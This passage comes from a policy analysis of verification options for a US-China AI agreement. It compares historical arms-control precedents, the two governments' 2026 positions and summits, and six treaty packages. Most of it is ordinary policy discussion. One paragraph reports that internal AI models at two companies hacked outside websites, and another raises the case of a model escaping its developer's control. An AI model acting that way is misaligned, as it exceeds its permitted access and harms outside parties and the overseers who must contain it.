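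Soviet secrecy clearly mattered. According to a State Department *Editorial Note*, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote in July 1962 that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that inspectors would locate Soviet missiles, but probably cared more about hiding the country's relative weakness. That fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. They argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because inspections are so revealing, but four more visits a year would probably have revealed little more than the first three, so politics in both capitals must explain part of the failure.

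American officials later tried to define how much verification was enough. In the 1980s Paul Nitze called verification effective if it detected any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker added that it should also reveal patterns of small violations, as the New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* recounts. Negotiators could apply this definition to AI, but someone would still have to decide which training runs were significant. Detecting violations in time would also be hard, since a large cluster could break a strict limit within hours.

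### Treaties that never happened

Governments will accept less than the treaties they signed suggest. In 1963 the negotiators left the tests that required inspections out of the ban, so the treaty doesn't show that they had failed to agree on inspections. Similarly, the INF inspections show only what the superpowers would allow once they had found a mild form of inspection.

*Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, covers failures as well as successes, and one of its cases is the informal halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958. The halt lasted nearly three years, under two American presidents, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Doubts about verification had complicated the talks on a permanent ban, but so had domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to win over world opinion.

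Successful agreements also had advantages besides verification. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that they served several aims at once. Supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, could see it as a step towards disarmament, a source of stability or a way to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. An AI agreement might similarly need support from both Americans who fear the technology and those who mainly want to stay ahead of China. Those aims would be hard to combine, because terms that preserved an American lead would be unattractive to China.

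Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to some deal before the design of verification matters. Better sensors can help only if the two governments already want an agreement.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better monitoring could make an AI agreement less likely. Daley is considering a modest treaty under which the United States and China would declare and monitor training runs above a certain size but would not have to stop them. Each would get warning of what the other was doing.

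A rival could combine harmless-looking records of chip use with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, which might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. The rival could also store the data and analyse them later with better AI. Fearing this, the inspected state would restrict what it provides, leaving more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents would then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which would increase the fear of spying.

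Privacy-preserving checks can answer a verifier's question without revealing the secret information behind the answer. A verifier that receives only hashes, or only a pass or fail from an agreed test, learns much less than an on-site inspector would. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argue that verification could expand the scope for cooperation between the two countries. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, but add that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

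Daley accepts that such tools help but doubts that they solve the problem. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, which is much less than protecting a whole treaty against a hostile government. Daley proposes a design rule called filterability, which says that the inspected state should be able to check what the verifying party collected, kept and disclosed. No such rule could limit what the rival's intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

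Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body could also help by reporting only whether a state has complied. But both sides would have to trust it, and the spying in Iraq shows why they might not.

The amount of detail in the reports may matter as much as the cryptography. If 100 data centres each gave a yes-or-no answer every three months, the verifying party would receive 400 answers a year. If each centre reported its chip use daily, the verifying party would receive 36,500 numbers a year and could probably work out when the largest training runs began.

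No AI negotiation has yet tested Daley's argument, and in the 1970s better monitoring by satellite clearly made agreement easier. The feedback Daley describes seems most likely when a new tool lets a rival learn more from data it already receives, and least likely when the tool replaces a person or a detailed log with a narrow answer.

Daley's modest treaty has another weakness. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, Soviet officials saw verifying military activities without disarmament as amounting to espionage. Chinese officials could say the same about reporting training runs that nobody had agreed to limit. Daley also concedes that a country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the AI race would have no reason to give warning.

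### What Washington and Beijing want

The United States objects most strongly to international bodies with power over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. This position rules out delegation to an international body, but not necessarily an agreement between two governments to check each other.

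American officials have given a different reason for refusing to slow down. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, said "We can't pause", because "the Chinese won't pause". Verification could partly answer that objection, but Bessent's government has asked for much less. Before the September talks, it suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress. At home, it relies on the voluntary White House accord.

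Sovereignty is central to China's public position. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on countries to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products, and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. China is also more willing than the United States to create institutions. At the launch of its World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control" and expressed some openness to international cooperation. A body that China founded and hosts would threaten its autonomy much less than one that could send inspectors into China.

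Before the September talks, a post from the Chinese state broadcaster set out two conditions that many observers took as the government's own. The two countries should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and the United States should prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies, including through outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has nearly met the second condition, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. This assessment seems generous, because Chinese officials would have no right to see those audits and little reason to accept them as proof.

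The condition could still be useful in a negotiation. A government that demands outside audits of American companies will find it harder to argue that similar audits of its own companies would violate its sovereignty.

Both governments would also struggle to carry out an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that expertise in frontier models and the authority to act often belong to different officials. In the United States, CAISI can evaluate models but cannot control their release. China has no agency with a clear mandate to assess frontier risks. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and the channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

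### The Trump–Xi meetings

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the Asia Society noted that the United States had issued no matching statement. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai said the meeting had helped put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing.

After another summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The channel is the closest the two countries have come to a practical arrangement, but it does not require either to limit its models.

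The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China repeated the principle of human control in its account, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

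If Bessent's account is right, the promise goes further than the one President Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither promise includes a way to check it, and an outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had considered an AI system's recommendation or approved it without thought. The governments announced no limit on training, exchange of chip records or right of inspection at either autumn meeting.

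### Other governments and the AI companies

China and the UAE have published domestic frameworks for managing frontier AI risks, Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, and the EU and India have issued guidance, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. All 193 members of the United Nations could take part in the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The forum lets smaller states speak but gives them no power over the United States or China.

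States' interests differ. The EU already has legal powers over foreign developers and would want any treaty to preserve those powers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have shown they will accept American checks in return for chips. Malaysia and Singapore might prefer a shared treaty to American licences they had no part in writing. The Netherlands and South Korea, which supply essential machines and memory, could ask for a say in the rules in return for helping to enforce them.

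Many people at the AI companies want governments to prepare for stronger measures. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major developers wrote to the US government, asking it to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 employees signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The same month, both companies disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. They paused training of their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening safeguards.

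IFP, an American think tank, divides the letter's case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automation would pose serious risks, and being able to slow down would be a good way to manage them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification would let both countries slow down without having to trust each other. Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

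This support weakens the argument that the industry would never tolerate verification. But the letter did not define the mechanism, and endorsing verification in general is easier than opening a particular building to Chinese inspectors. A company may also favour a slowdown that binds its competitors but object to one that exposes its own models.

### Six packages compared

The table gives estimates of how likely states are to accept six arrangements, from a simple communications channel to a halt on frontier training enforced by an international body. "Likely" means a government could agree within about two years without a major change of policy. "Possible" means it would need substantial concessions in return, and "unlikely" means it would first have to change its position on something important.

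| | Incident channel | Parallel national audits | Shared chip declarations | Remote monitoring of large clusters | Quota inspections | Internationally enforced halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westphalian sovereignty | Unchanged | Unchanged | Very small loss | Small loss without an off-switch | Small loss | Large loss |
| Interdependence sovereignty | Unchanged | Unchanged | Better control of chips, but others see the flows | Some data leave by agreement | Little change | Outsiders restrict chip trade |
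| Domestic sovereignty | Slightly stronger if companies must report | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | More power over companies, less choice in using it |
| International legal sovereignty | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged with consent and a real exit | Reduced if states cannot refuse or leave |
| Secrets exposed | Failures and weak points | Few, unless states exchange results | Size and rough location of chip stocks | Patterns of chip use | Equipment, layout and some records | Potentially research, models and sites |
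| Closest precedent | 1963 hotline | Convention on Nuclear Safety | New START data exchange | Test-ban stations and IAEA cameras | INF Treaty | Baruch Plan |
| Washington | Likely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Beijing | Likely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Smaller states | Likely | Likely, but many lack staff | Likely if it helps them get chips | Possible | Possible | Unlikely without a vote |

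An **incident channel** is the easiest to accept because the two governments have already agreed to one in principle and it gives neither any authority over the other. In June 1963, while the talks on test inspections were failing, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline. Getting governments to use a channel is harder. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Officials might also delay reporting that a model had escaped its developer's control, because the report would reveal a weakness. The channel would be less promising if either side ignored an urgent message or used a report mainly to embarrass the other.

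**Parallel national audits** match the approach in Sheehan (2026), *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably not possible now. The two countries could instead improve safety for their own reasons while exchanging some testing methods. Similarly, members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, including the United States and China, report on how they regulate nuclear power plants and answer one another's questions, but they don't inspect one another's plants.

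This arrangement would build expertise but verify very little. Sheehan argues that officials can often tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. That helps them judge competence, but a well-prepared official could still conceal a training run. Audits would provide stronger evidence if each country let the other choose some of the tests and see the results. They would provide weaker evidence if American companies chose lenient auditors under the accord, or if China's audits continued to focus on political content.

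Sheehan also says the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for looser chip controls. That makes sense for safety work each country needs anyway, but a treaty limiting both countries would be a contract in Krasner's sense. Ruling out all bargaining over chips in treaty talks would remove one of the few things Washington could offer.

**Shared chip declarations** would be the first package to give outsiders a regular account of each country's capacity. The United States has little experience collecting this information at home, and its companies would want to keep their exact numbers from competitors. China might have more to hide, because an honest declaration would include any Nvidia chips that Chinese companies had obtained in breach of American export rules, and could expose their suppliers. If China had fewer chips than its rivals believed, it would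 also want to hide the shortage, as the British Admiralty did in 1932.

Negotiators could start with regional totals and promise not to punish companies for past imports that they declare. The United States is likely to become more interested as China makes more of its own chips, and China would be more interested if the exchange gave its companies more reliable access to foreign chips. A treaty declaration would appeal to Malaysia or Singapore if it replaced some American licensing, but not if it only added to the existing paperwork.

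**Remote monitoring of large clusters** involves only a small loss of Westphalian sovereignty, so the main objections concern secrecy and reliability. After the dispute over the H20 chip, China is unlikely to trust a monitor that depends on American chips or software. American laboratories would worry just as much about Chinese equipment on their networks. This distrust could ease if engineers from both countries built sensors together and tried to break them before either government committed to a treaty.

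The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is a precedent for doing the technical work first. A Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in its monitoring system. Daley points out that the work on AI can't take that long and recommends short cycles of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises. A test that measured how much information the sensors leaked, as well as how much they detected, would address the worry Coe and Vaynman describe.

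States would be harder to persuade to accept **quota inspections**, even though the INF Treaty shows how to limit inspectors' authority. Inspectors would enter private buildings that contain some of the most valuable secrets in the US or Chinese economy. China has admitted foreign inspectors for export checks and company audits, but under pressure, with Chinese officials involved, and never to its leading AI laboratories. The United States has not faced a comparable demand about its data centres.

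A few trial visits to civilian data centres would be a sensible test of whether escorts, covered screens and agreed tools are good enough. A high training limit would also make inspections easier to accept. A serious accident might persuade both governments to accept more risk of spying, but it could make them less willing if one side blamed the other. The UAE already accepts American reviews, so international inspectors working under reciprocal rules could reduce foreign influence there.

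An **internationally enforced halt** is the only package that could seriously reduce all four kinds of sovereignty. The version Scher and colleagues propose conflicts directly with the United States' rejection of centralised governance and China's emphasis on sovereignty. It would also require smaller states, which would have no veto, to give up the most sovereignty.

An international enforcer would become more realistic if leaders in both countries concluded that nobody could control superintelligence, because winning the race would then be worthless. Even then, each government might prefer to halt training under its own laws and let the other's inspectors check, which would give up much less Westphalian sovereignty. The remaining problem would be third countries with enough chips to continue training. Giving them a vote on the rules would probably win over more of them than threatening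 to bomb their data centres.
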